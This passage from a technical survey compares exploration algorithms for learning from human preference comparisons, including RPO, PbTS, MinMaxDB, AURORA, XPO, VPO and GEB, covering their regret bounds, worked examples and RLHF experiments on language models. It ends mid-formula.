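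Up to logarithms, RPO's regret is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$, compared with $d^3\sqrt{\kappa T}$ for PR-LSVI. With 200 features, the factor that depends on $d$ is about 2,800 for RPO and 8 million for PR-LSVI. However, RPO's regret leaves out the extra episodes its oracle needs, which may be many, while PR-LSVI's regret includes the episodes it uses to learn the transitions. Leaving out the oracle's episodes is reasonable if the environment is a simulator and only the human answers are expensive.

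A variant of RPO centers the noise at zero instead of at the fitted reward. It may choose bad policies throughout training, but after about $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ comparisons it can output a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best.

Waiting for a person to answer a question in every round is impractical, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also give a batched version, LRPO-OD. It collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them until the determinant of the matrix $\Sigma$, computed as if it had asked about every pair, has grown by a fixed factor. This determinant measures how much the comparisons would reveal about the reward weights. With 200 features, trajectory feature vectors of length at most 1 and a growth factor of 2, a million rounds need at most about 2,500 batches. Several people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time.

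To choose its questions, LRPO-OD then repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant the most. It stops when the determinant is as large as if it had asked about every pair once. If 99 pairs in a batch differ in nearly the same way and one differs in a new way, the unusual pair increases the determinant more than another copy of the common kind. In the worst case this saves no questions, because regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires on the order of $T$ questions.

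Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, using the task's built-in reward to generate the preferences. Their oracle was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. All versions came close to PPO trained on the true reward, and LRPO-OD did best with far fewer questions than the others. The experiment shows that the method can run, but not that it meets the theorem's conditions, since PPO isn't guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy. They acknowledge that calling such an oracle in every round may take a lot of computation and that they tested only simple control tasks with synthetic feedback.

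### Sampling from the posterior

For nonlinear rewards and transitions, Wu and Sun propose PbTS (Preference-based Thompson Sampling). In each round, it draws a reward function and a transition model from the posterior, finds the best policy for them, and runs both that policy and the previous round's policy. A labeler compares the two resulting trajectories if their difference in reward varies enough, on average, between two reward functions drawn from the posterior.

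Up to constants and logarithms, the average regret over the prior is at most

$$T\epsilon+H^2d_P\sqrt{T\log N_P}+\kappa\,d_R\sqrt{T\log N_R}.$$

Here $d_P$ is the $\ell_1$ eluder dimension of the transition models and $d_R$ is that of the differences in reward between two trajectories, both at precision $1/T$. $N_P$ and $N_R$ are bracketing numbers, which are similar to covering numbers and count the pairs of functions needed to enclose every member of the class from above and below.

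The $\ell_1$ dimension is never larger than the usual one, but here it appears directly instead of under a square root. Its benefit for the number of questions is also limited. Wu and Sun prove two bounds on this number, one of order $T^{2b}$ times the usual dimension and one of order $T^{b+1/2}$ times the $\ell_1$ dimension. With a million rounds and $b=1/4$, the second bound is smaller only if the $\ell_1$ dimension is more than 32 times smaller than the usual one. Wu and Sun leave open whether one bound can combine the lower power of $T$ with the smaller dimension.

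PbTS samples from the posterior instead of searching a confidence set, and Wu and Sun identify this sampling as the computational bottleneck. Under the Bradley-Terry likelihood, the posterior has no convenient formula, even with a linear reward and a Gaussian prior. For a neural network, a common approximation is to train several copies on resampled data and pick one at random. This approximation has worked well on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, but the theorem covers only exact sampling.

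PbTS also needs an oracle that finds the best policy for the sampled model. In a tabular MDP with a reward for each step, dynamic programming does this. If the reward depends on the whole trajectory, the regret bound still holds, but Wu and Sun say it is unclear how to plan efficiently even in the tabular case.

### When there are few actions

When each episode has a single step and the number $K$ of actions is small, a learner can avoid searching the function class. It still needs a way to fit functions to data, but it can do the rest of the computation by going through the actions one by one.

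*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) studies a learner that sees a context, picks two of $K$ actions and learns which one won. Earlier work had found an intractable algorithm with optimal regret and a tractable one with regret of order $T^{2/3}$. The paper's algorithm, MinMaxDB, is efficient and its regret has the optimal dependence on $T$, given an online regression oracle. The oracle predicts the outcome of each comparison before seeing it, and its total squared error must be close to that of the best function in the class.

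In each round, MinMaxDB asks the oracle for predictions on all pairs of actions. It puts them in a matrix $\hat Y$, whose entries run from −1 (the first action always loses) to 1 (it always wins). It then looks for probabilities $p$ such that every action $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_b\hat Y[i,b]\,p[b]+\frac{2}{\gamma\,p[i]}\le\frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$

The sum is the oracle's predicted advantage of action $i$ over an action drawn from $p$. The algorithm's parameter $\gamma$ is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in PR-LSVI's bound. With ten actions and $\gamma=1{,}000$, the right side is 0.05, so no action can have a predicted advantage above 0.05. An action with a predicted advantage of 0 must have probability at least 0.04, while one at −0.5 needs only about 0.004. Weak actions therefore keep a small probability, in case the oracle is wrong about them. Some $p$ always satisfies these $K$ conditions, and finding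 one is a convex problem that takes time polynomial in $K$.

In each round, MinMaxDB draws both actions independently from $p$. Whatever the true preferences are, the expected regret in that round is at most $5K/\gamma$ plus $\gamma/4$ times the oracle's expected squared error. A round with high expected regret therefore also gives the oracle an informative example. With the best choice of $\gamma$, total regret is at most $\sqrt{5KT\cdot\text{Reg}}$, where Reg bounds the oracle's excess squared error. For a finite class of $N$ functions, Reg is of order $\log N$.

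This bound depends on the number of actions, $K$, instead of the eluder dimension. A class of neural networks can therefore have an exponentially large eluder dimension and still be easy to explore with ten actions. In the bump problem with ten billion directions, however, $K$ is ten billion, so both the bound and the running time are too large to be useful.

The oracle itself may also need a lot of computation. For a finite class of $N$ functions, the standard way to get $\text{Reg}\approx\log N$ is to keep a weight for every function, which takes time proportional to $N$. For linear functions, fast online methods exist, and the algorithm that uses them as its oracle has regret of order $\sqrt{dKT}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For deep networks, gradient descent often predicts well, but it has no guarantee that holds for every sequence of examples.

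MinMaxDB doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model and can handle cyclic preferences. Its regret compares the learner's random choice with the best reply to that choice, so a learner that plays a von Neumann winner has zero regret. But MinMaxDB does need realizability, and Saha and Krishnamurthy give evidence that without that assumption, the known techniques for bandits with rewards don't extend to comparisons.

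### Asking fewer questions

MinMaxDB requests a comparison in every round. Sekhari and colleagues designed AURORA to request one only when it can't already identify the best action, and AURORA's guarantees again depend on the eluder dimension.

AURORA keeps a version space of functions close to the oracle's past predictions on the pairs AURORA has queried. For each new context, it lists every action that is best under some function in this set. If the list contains a single action, AURORA plays it without a query. Otherwise it picks two actions from the list and queries a comparison between them. It picks uniformly until the widths add up to about $\sqrt T$, then favors actions that the oracle predicts will do well.

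Suppose the best action beats every other by a margin of at least $\Delta$ in every context. If two actions remain on the list, some two functions in the version space must disagree by at least $\Delta$, and the counting lemma limits how often that can happen. With eluder dimension $d$ at precision $\Delta$, and leaving out logarithms, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Regret}_T\le\min\Big\{\sqrt{KT\beta},\ \frac{K^2\beta^2d}{\Delta}\Big\},\qquad\text{Queries}_T\le\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{K^3\beta^3d^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\},$$

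where $\beta$ is the size of the version space's error budget. AURORA doesn't need to know $\Delta$. The second term in each bound hardly grows with $T$, so the learner eventually asks almost no more questions.

With $d=10$ and $\Delta=0.1$, the factor $d^2/\Delta^2$ is only 10,000, but with ten actions and $\beta=10$ it is multiplied by a million, so the theorem guarantees no savings during the first ten billion rounds. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on the eluder dimension can be improved. Any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ needs on the order of $T$ questions on some problem where $\Delta=\sqrt{K/T}$, so the dependence on the margin can't be improved.

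Having few actions also makes it easier to search the version space, which is hard in general. Foster and colleagues' AdaCB, an algorithm that learns from rewards, uses a weighted regression oracle to compute a confidence bound for each action and eliminates actions that can't be best. To compute the bound, it adds an artificial example with a high reward for one action, refits, and increases the example's weight until the model fits the real data too poorly. The prediction at that point is roughly the action's highest plausible reward. Ten actions require ten such searches per context, but $10^{470}$ responses would first have to be narrowed down, for example with a reference policy.

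Sekhari and colleagues extend AURORA to episodes of $H$ steps by running one copy for each step. An expert compares single actions by the reward the expert would get by taking over afterwards. The bounds grow by a factor of $H$, and the learner can outperform the expert, because choosing the best action by this measure at every step can improve on the expert's own policy. This works because the expert gives feedback at every step, so the learner doesn't have to infer which actions in a trajectory earned the reward.

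### Using ordinary regression

An online regression oracle has to predict well on any sequence of examples, while an offline oracle only has to fit a batch of independent examples from one distribution, as in ordinary supervised learning. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Saha and Schapire, 2025) replaces the online oracle with an offline one for learning from comparisons. The method also handles continuous actions, with regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithmic factors. In the paper's experiments, it had much lower regret than existing methods.

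Qin and Zhang's algorithm OE2D, which learns from rewards, needs very few calls to the offline oracle. It divides the run into periods, each at least as long as all the earlier ones combined, and refits the reward function only at the start of each period. A million rounds need about 20 fits, or about five if the learner knows the number of rounds in advance. PR-LSVI and PbTS refit in every round, so with a neural network they could require a million training runs.

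Between fits, OE2D has to choose actions that do well under the current estimate and also provide useful data for the next one. For each context, it picks the distribution $p$ that minimizes

$$\max_{\lambda}\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\lambda}[\hat f(a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[\hat f(a)]+\tfrac1\gamma\,\text{Coverage}(p,\lambda)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over the distributions the learner wants to compete with. The coverage term is large if two functions in the class can agree on actions from $p$ but disagree about the average reward under $\lambda$.

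For a general class, computing this term means finding the two functions that disagree most, which is the same nonconcave search that makes confidence widths hard to compute. Qin and Zhang avoid this search by using simpler upper bounds. With a few separate actions, the bound is the sum of $\lambda(a)/p(a)$. They also give a formula for the bound when rewards are generalized linear in each context. In both cases the problem becomes convex in $p$.

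The regret is of order $\sqrt{DT\log N}$, where $D$ is the number of actions in the first case and, in the second, the number of features times the squared ratio of the link function's steepest slope to its shallowest. The theorem assumes that contexts are independent draws from one distribution, although an extension allows mild shifts. This assumption is plausible for prompts, but it makes the guarantee weaker than AURORA's, which holds for any sequence of contexts.

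OE2D can also handle a very large number of actions if the learner competes only with policies that make no action more than $1/h$ times as likely as a base distribution does. In that case $D=1/h$, so with $h=0.001$ the regret bound is the same as for 1,000 actions, however many there are.

*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2026) removes a different restriction, that a function class must contain the true losses. An adversary chooses the losses, and the learner competes with the best of $N$ policies. The algorithm uses independent samples of contexts and an exact oracle that returns the lowest total cost of any policy on given data. The number and size of its oracle calls are polynomial in $T$, $K$ and $\log N$. It had been a well-known open problem whether an efficient algorithm could achieve the optimal $\sqrt T$ rate in this setting. The learner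 observes losses instead of comparisons, so the result doesn't overcome the obstacle that Saha and Krishnamurthy describe.

### Many steps with deterministic transitions

In a linear Markov decision process, the average of any function of the next state is linear in the current features. Linear Bellman completeness guarantees this only for functions that are the maximum of a linear function over the next actions. The usual exploration bonuses are not linear, so adding them can produce value functions that the guarantee doesn't cover. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore explore without bonuses or confidence sets, assuming that transitions are deterministic, though the starting state and the rewards can be random.

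The algorithm works through the episode one step at a time and records which feature directions it can reach at each step. To look for a new direction, it defines a reward equal to the features' component in that direction, and plans for this reward and for its negative. If a resulting policy often produces features outside the known subspace, the algorithm adds a direction, which can happen at most $d$ times per step. If none of these policies does, no other policy can leave the subspace much more often than these do.

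The algorithm plans backwards from the invented reward using least squares. Because the transitions are deterministic, the regression targets contain no noise, and the fit is exact in every direction the data cover. Errors therefore don't build up from one step to the next as they would with random transitions.

In a second phase, the algorithm estimates the real reward weights from observed rewards and plans using the estimate. It returns a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, and both the number of episodes and the running time are polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\epsilon$. The only oracle it needs finds the best action for given weights, which is trivial when there are few actions. The second phase takes at least on the order of $d^5H^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, or about $3\times10^{14}$ for $d=200$, $H=10$ and $\epsilon\approx1$.

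Mhammedi and colleagues assume that the learner observes rewards. But the first phase never uses the real rewards, so it would work unchanged for a learner that receives only comparisons. The second phase would have to estimate the weights from comparisons of whole trajectories, for example by maximum likelihood, which their theorem doesn't cover.

Text generation fits the assumption about transitions, since the prompt is random and every transition after it is deterministic. Completeness is much harder to justify, because it requires the best score available at the next token to be a linear function of the current features for every possible list of weights, not just the true one.

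### The methods side by side

The guarantees in this table omit constants, logarithms and the slope of the link function. $N$ is the size of the function class. MinMaxDB, AURORA, OE2D and the offline dueling method apply to single-step problems.

| Method | Feedback | Function class | Oracle | Guarantee | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-LSVI | Comparisons | Rewards and transitions linear in $d$ features | None if there are few actions | Regret $d^3H^{5/2}\sqrt T$ plus a large fixed term | Polynomial in $d$, $H$ and the number of actions per round |
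| RPO | Comparisons | Linear rewards, any transitions | Reinforcement learning for a given reward | Regret $\sqrt{d^3T}$ | One logistic fit and one oracle call per round |
| PbTS | Comparisons | Rewards and transitions with small $\ell_1$ eluder dimension | Posterior sampling and planning | Regret of order $\sqrt T$ times the $\ell_1$ dimensions, on average over the prior | Posterior draws and one planning call per round |
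| MinMaxDB | Comparisons | Any class, $K$ actions | Online regression | Regret $\sqrt{KT\log N}$ | Polynomial in $K$ per round, plus the oracle |
| AURORA | Comparisons | Transitive preferences, $K$ actions | Online regression | Regret $\sqrt{KT\log N}$, and few questions if the margin is large and the eluder dimension small | The oracle, plus a search for the remaining actions |
| Offline dueling method | Comparisons | General preferences, continuous actions | Offline regression | Regret $\sqrt{dT}$ | Efficient given the oracle |
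| OE2D | Rewards | Few actions, or generalized linear rewards in each context | Offline regression | Regret $\sqrt{DT\log N}$ | About $\log T$ fits, plus a convex problem per round |
| Subspace search | Rewards | Linear Bellman complete, deterministic transitions | Best action for given weights | A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best | Polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\epsilon$ |

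## How is exploration done when language models are trained?

Most online training of language models uses none of the algorithms in the table above. Standard methods explore passively, relying only on the model's own randomness for variety (Li, Oh and Li, 2025, *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*).

Researchers have tried two ways to improve on this. One adds a term to the training loss that favors unfamiliar responses. The other estimates how uncertain the reward is and uses the estimate to decide which responses to compare.

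### DPO and its online version

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a language model to comparisons without training a separate reward model. It starts from the closed form for the best policy under the KL-regularized objective and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

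Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt $x$ add up to 1. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels from their difference in reward. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\sum\log\Phi\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

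where $\Phi$ is the logistic function, $y^+$ is the preferred response in each comparison and $y^-$ the other one.

Every language model therefore implies a reward function. If $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the implied difference in reward is $0.1\times\ln4$, or about 0.14. This corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.53.

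Online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, refits the model with this loss after every new comparison. Iterative DPO refits it in only a few rounds, each with thousands of prompts.

### When is sampling from the current policy enough?

If rewards differ by at most $R$, the best regularized policy makes any response at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. At $\beta=R$, this factor is about 2.7, so the starting model fairly often writes any response that the best policy writes often, and a learner will see those responses without looking for them. The factor is about 22,000 at $\beta=R/10$ and about $10^{43}$ at $\beta=R/100$.

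Xie and colleagues point out that guarantees for passive methods grow with the largest ratio between the probability that a policy in the class gives a response and the probability that the reference policy gives it. This ratio can be exponential in $1/\beta$, as in the lower bound for Online DPO.

A learner can still reach responses that the starting model almost never generates, if it can get there in stages. Each update moves the policy toward better responses, and the next samples come from the improved policy. Asghari and colleagues attribute the advantage of online over offline methods to this effect. But each stage works only if the current policy already generates a better response occasionally.

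Li and colleagues tested a case with no such stages, a bandit with 1,000 options in which the starting policy rarely chose the best one. They trained the policy with DPO for 5,000 rounds of 32 comparisons each, or 160,000 in total. The policy never tried the best option and put nearly all its probability on an inferior one. Each option had its own parameter, so comparisons of other options gave no information about the best one. A language model shares its parameters across responses and prompts, which could make a rare response easier or harder to find.

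### XPO adds one term to the loss

XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, makes the learner optimistic without computing a confidence set. Its derivation uses the same identity as DPO. For the true reward and the best regularized policy, $\beta\log Z(x)$ equals $V^*(x)$, the highest regularized value anyone can achieve on the prompt. Rearranging gives

$$V^*(x)=r^*(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_\beta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}$$

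for every response $\tilde y$, however good or bad it is.

Now treat each policy in the class as a guess at $\pi^*_\beta$. An optimistic learner should favor guesses that imply a high value. On the right-hand side, the reward and the reference probability of $\tilde y$ are the same for every guess, so the implied value is higher when the policy gives $\tilde y$ a lower probability. XPO therefore minimizes

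$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are responses that the reference policy wrote to past prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. At $\alpha=0$ only the DPO loss remains.

Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy writes A with probability 0.9, B with probability about 0.1, and C once in a million attempts. The comparisons so far show that A and B are equally good, and nobody has ever seen C. With $\beta=0.1$, consider two guesses:

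| Guess about C | Probability of A | Probability of C | Implied value | $\log\pi(\text{A})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as A and B | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Better by 2 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.62 | −6.3 |

Both guesses keep the odds between A and B at nine to one, so they have the same DPO loss. The added term is much lower for the second guess, so XPO switches to it and generates C almost every time. If C is bad, the comparisons raise the DPO loss of the second guess and the learner drops it. Nothing in online DPO moves the learner off the first guess, under which C would appear about once in half a million rounds.

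XPO also changes the sampling, drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. In the example, two draws from the optimistic policy would almost always both be C, and comparing C with itself gives the learner no information. Xie and colleagues found that sampling both responses from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Their theorem also allows the second response to come from another fixed policy or from a past policy chosen at random. The reference policy can be a poor comparison late in training, which is the problem SE-POPO addresses.

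### The guarantee and its price

Xie and colleagues assume that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the best regularized policy and that no policy in it changes the log-probability of a response by more than $V/\beta$ from the reference policy. They also assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The best of the policies after $T$ rounds then falls short of the optimal $J_\beta$ by at most

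$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverability of the policies over whole responses.

The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. In the two-response problem on which Online DPO fails, coverability is at most 2 for any $\beta$. However, the bound does include a factor of $e^{2R}$, which comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, and the number of comparisons depends on the square of this factor. The square is about 55 for reward differences up to 1 and 485 million for differences up to 5.

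The theorem covers the number of comparisons but not the computation needed to minimize the loss. If a policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from the normalizing term $\log Z$, then $\log Z$ cancels in the DPO loss. The loss is therefore convex, and standard software can find its minimum in polynomial time. The added term involves only one response, so $\log Z$ does not cancel and the term is concave. Minimizing a concave function is as hard as maximizing a convex one, which is also the difficulty in searching for an optimistic policy under trajectory feedback.

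The sum is therefore nonconvex in general, and no known polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find its global minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks. When $\beta$ is at least about as large as $R$, the loss becomes convex again, but the best policy is then so close to the reference policy that passive exploration would be enough. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi later proved, under a standard hardness assumption, that an algorithm that explores only through training cannot run in polynomial time in general.

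XPO still makes the optimistic step much easier to attempt. GOLF and similar algorithms maximize over a confidence set defined by constraints that are not differentiable. XPO's loss is differentiable, so an engineer can add one line to existing DPO code and run gradient descent. But the guarantee doesn't cover the result, because gradient descent may stop at a local minimum.

The first experiments, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, each with a large batch of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge responses and corrects the score for their length, XPO scored 29.4% and iterative DPO 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, XPO scored 27.2% and iterative DPO 24.9%. They warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change a win rate by 3 or 4 points, so differences of about 2 points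 are weak evidence.

### VPO and SELM arrive at nearly the same term

Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at almost the same time as Xie and colleagues. Cen and colleagues' VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization) starts from reward functions instead of policies. It fits a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, with a bonus for reward functions under which the best policy would achieve a high value.

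This bonus runs into the problem that comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift. In their monograph, Chen and colleagues describe how VPO solves it by subtracting the average reward of a fixed calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, which cancels the shift. Using the DPO identity again, the calibrated value is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

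The reference probability doesn't depend on the policy the learner is training, so only $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ matters. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, this is XPO's added term, averaged over responses instead of summed over past ones. With the opposite sign, the same term makes the learner pessimistic, which is useful when it must rely on a fixed data set.

SELM (self-exploring language models), from Zhang and colleagues, also subtracts the reward of a response sampled from the reference policy and gets the same term. Xie and colleagues note that the SELM paper gives no bound on the number of comparisons needed.

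VPO does have a theorem, for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. Its regret is of order

$$e^{2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa\,d\,T},$$

up to logarithms, where $r_{\max}$ limits the length of the weight vector and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio between the calibration and reference probabilities of a response. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponential factor is about 160,000. This bound therefore has the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ that deliberate exploration is supposed to remove.

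A 2025 refinement by Li and Yan, which Chen and colleagues also describe, uses the current policy for calibration and draws the two responses from the current and previous policies. For a bandit with separate options, its regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ and depends only polynomially on the other parameters. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 0.52, close to the usual one half. But this setting has no function class to connect one response to another, so the result can't explain success with $10^{470}$ possible responses.

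### Do these bonuses produce optimism?

Li and colleagues argue that the theory behind such bonuses fails. They consider a learner that fits a reward with a bonus for the highest regularized value, without calibration, and then trains the best policy for that reward. The bonus is

$$\beta\log\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

If we write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Its average under the reference policy is the sum of all of $\pi$'s probabilities, which is 1. The logarithm of this average is therefore 0 for every policy, so the bonus doesn't change which policies the learner gets.

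The cancellation is another form of the shift problem. Adding a constant to every response's reward can produce the entire bonus without changing the policy. Calibration prevents this, so the terms that XPO, VPO and SELM actually add to the loss do not vanish. Li and colleagues accept that these implementations work in practice, but attribute this to adaptations and approximations that hold only for the KL penalty. They also object that VPO's code uses rejected responses instead of the calibration policy that the derivation assumes.

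With other penalties, the uncalibrated bonus can discourage exploration. For the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy instead of the trained one, the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the reference policy. This is largest when the two policies are identical, so it pulls the learner back toward the reference policy, where it started. XPO's bonus has the opposite sign.

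Li and colleagues propose the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) as a fix. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the bonus increases with the average of a function $u$ over responses from the reference policy, where $u$ decreases as $\pi(y\mid x)$ increases. They try $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\text{arctanh}(1-\pi)$, adding a constant where necessary. Choosing $-\log\pi$ gives the term in XPO and SELM, so GEB includes them as special cases. In practice, they compute the bonus only on rejected responses to avoid lowering the probability of preferred ones.

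They prove that GEB satisfies a condition they call optimism, which says that the bonus must raise a response's probability more when the sampling policy generates it less often. This condition is weaker than optimism in the regret proofs, which requires the learner's estimate to be at least as high as the true value with high probability, and it doesn't imply a regret bound. Rarity also differs from uncertainty, since a response can be rare because it is gibberish that is already known to be bad.

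The main experiment trained two models for three rounds, with one reward model providing the preferences and scoring the results. These are the win rates against the starting model under the KL penalty:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

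The earlier bonuses changed the win rate by −1.5 to +1.3 points compared with DPO, with no consistent direction. GEB raised it by 1.2 to 2.6 points, and most of these gains were statistically significant when Li and colleagues repeated the runs five times. They picked the bonus strength that performed best, which gives GEB an advantage over DPO, since DPO has no such setting. The variety of the responses hardly changed. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.270 with DPO and 0.269 to 0.274 with GEB.

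Exploration should help most when good responses are rare, and a second experiment supports this. Li and colleagues removed the math problems that the Qwen2.5-7B model could solve within two attempts and trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. They then gave the trained models 16 attempts at each problem from three benchmarks. Models trained with DPO solved 56.9% of the problems on average, and those trained with versions of GEB solved 61.9% to 62.8%. On AIME 2025, a hard high-school competition, the figures were 23.2% for DPO and 28.2% to 29.5% for GEB.

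In the main experiment, performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss, and a much larger bonus made training worse. A bonus this small shifts the policy only slightly toward less common responses, whereas the optimistic learner in the three-response example switches almost completely to the unknown response.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that many bonuses are averages over responses from the current policy, which a learner can't estimate well from old data that cover few of those responses. The paper proposes a bonus that depends on the collected data instead.

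### Ensembles in place of confidence sets

In the regret proofs, the width of the confidence set measures what the learner doesn't know. None of the bonuses in XPO, VPO, SELM and GEB measures this. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) keeps the approach used in the proofs, for a family of penalties that includes KL. Its algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, adds an explicit uncertainty bonus, and chooses the best policy for the sum. For a neural network, however, computing the width requires a difficult search.

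Engineers can avoid searching the entire confidence set by training an ensemble, which is a fixed number of reward models with different random starting points, and measuring how much their predictions disagree about a pair of responses. The predictions converge where there is plenty of data but still depend on the starting points where there is little. Measuring the disagreement takes a single pass through each model, but an ensemble of 100 can miss a disagreement that a search over the entire set would find.

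Training 100 copies of a large network would be far too expensive. Asghari and colleagues instead use an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input $Z$, a number that selects one member of an ensemble. All the members share one large network, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model without its output layer. It turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, from which small networks called heads compute the reward:

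- With $Z=0$, a single head gives the best estimate of the reward. Its training also updates the shared network.
- With $Z$ from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of two more heads to that estimate. One of them keeps its random initial weights forever, and the other learns from the comparisons.

The fixed random head makes the members disagree at first. The trainable head learns to cancel its effect where there are comparisons, so the members still disagree mainly on unfamiliar responses. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Li and colleagues describe methods of estimating uncertainty, including epistemic neural networks, as generally requiring too much computation for large language models, but this design estimates uncertainty with little extra computation.

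Sharing the network makes the ensemble less accurate. If the network maps two responses to the same list of numbers, each head gives both responses the same reward, so the ensemble shows no uncertainty about how they compare, even if people would clearly prefer one.

### How the Gemma experiment worked

For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, sampling each token from the five most likely. These form 120 pairs. For each pair, the 100 ensemble members predict the probability that a person prefers the first response, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair on which their predictions vary most.

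Suppose all 100 members predict 0.5 for one pair. The variance is zero, so the algorithm doesn't request a label, even though the answer is unpredictable. The members already agree that both answers are equally likely, so a label would change their predictions little. If half of them predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is also 0.5 but the variance is 0.16, and a label will help show which half is wrong.

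One prompt in the experiment asked whether a comment about getting water from food was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

After each batch of 64 labels, the algorithm updates the reward model and then the policy. For a pair of responses $y$ and $y'$, the policy update changes the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

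$$p(y\text{ preferred to }y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon,$$

where $p$ comes from the reward model. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant $\epsilon$ an affirmative nudge. Each pair is used in both orders. If $p=0.7$, the two signals are +0.2 and −0.2 without the nudge, and with $\epsilon=0.05$, say, they are +0.25 and −0.15. On balance, training then raises the probability of what the model has written.

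A penalty also keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own past weights, instead of the fixed reference policy in $J_\beta$.

The experiment used simulated preferences instead of human raters. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model decided which one won. This made the simulated choices as noisy as the theory assumes. Because the Gemini reward model is much larger than Gemma 9B, the learner had to approximate preferences more complex than its own reward model. The experiment also used the simulator to evaluate the trained models on 1,000 prompts held out from training.

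### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The headline comparison, fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000, is with offline training, which collects all its comparisons from the starting model. Asghari and colleagues also tested two methods in between:

| Method | Where the responses come from | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | A random pair |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | A random pair |
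| Online | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | A random pair |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The pair with the most disagreement |

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. The tenfold gain therefore comes partly from fresh responses and partly from choosing informative pairs.

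Asghari and colleagues ran two ablations on the version of the online method that has no ensemble. When they removed the reward model and updated the policy directly from the comparisons, as DPO does, the policy did better than with offline training but much worse than with the full online method. When they removed the affirmative nudge, performance rose at first and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy prevented the collapse, but the final policy was worse than with the nudge. A large part of the label savings therefore depends on keeping online training stable, which the regret bounds don't address.

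The thousandfold gain is an extrapolation from the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac na\right)^{-b},$$

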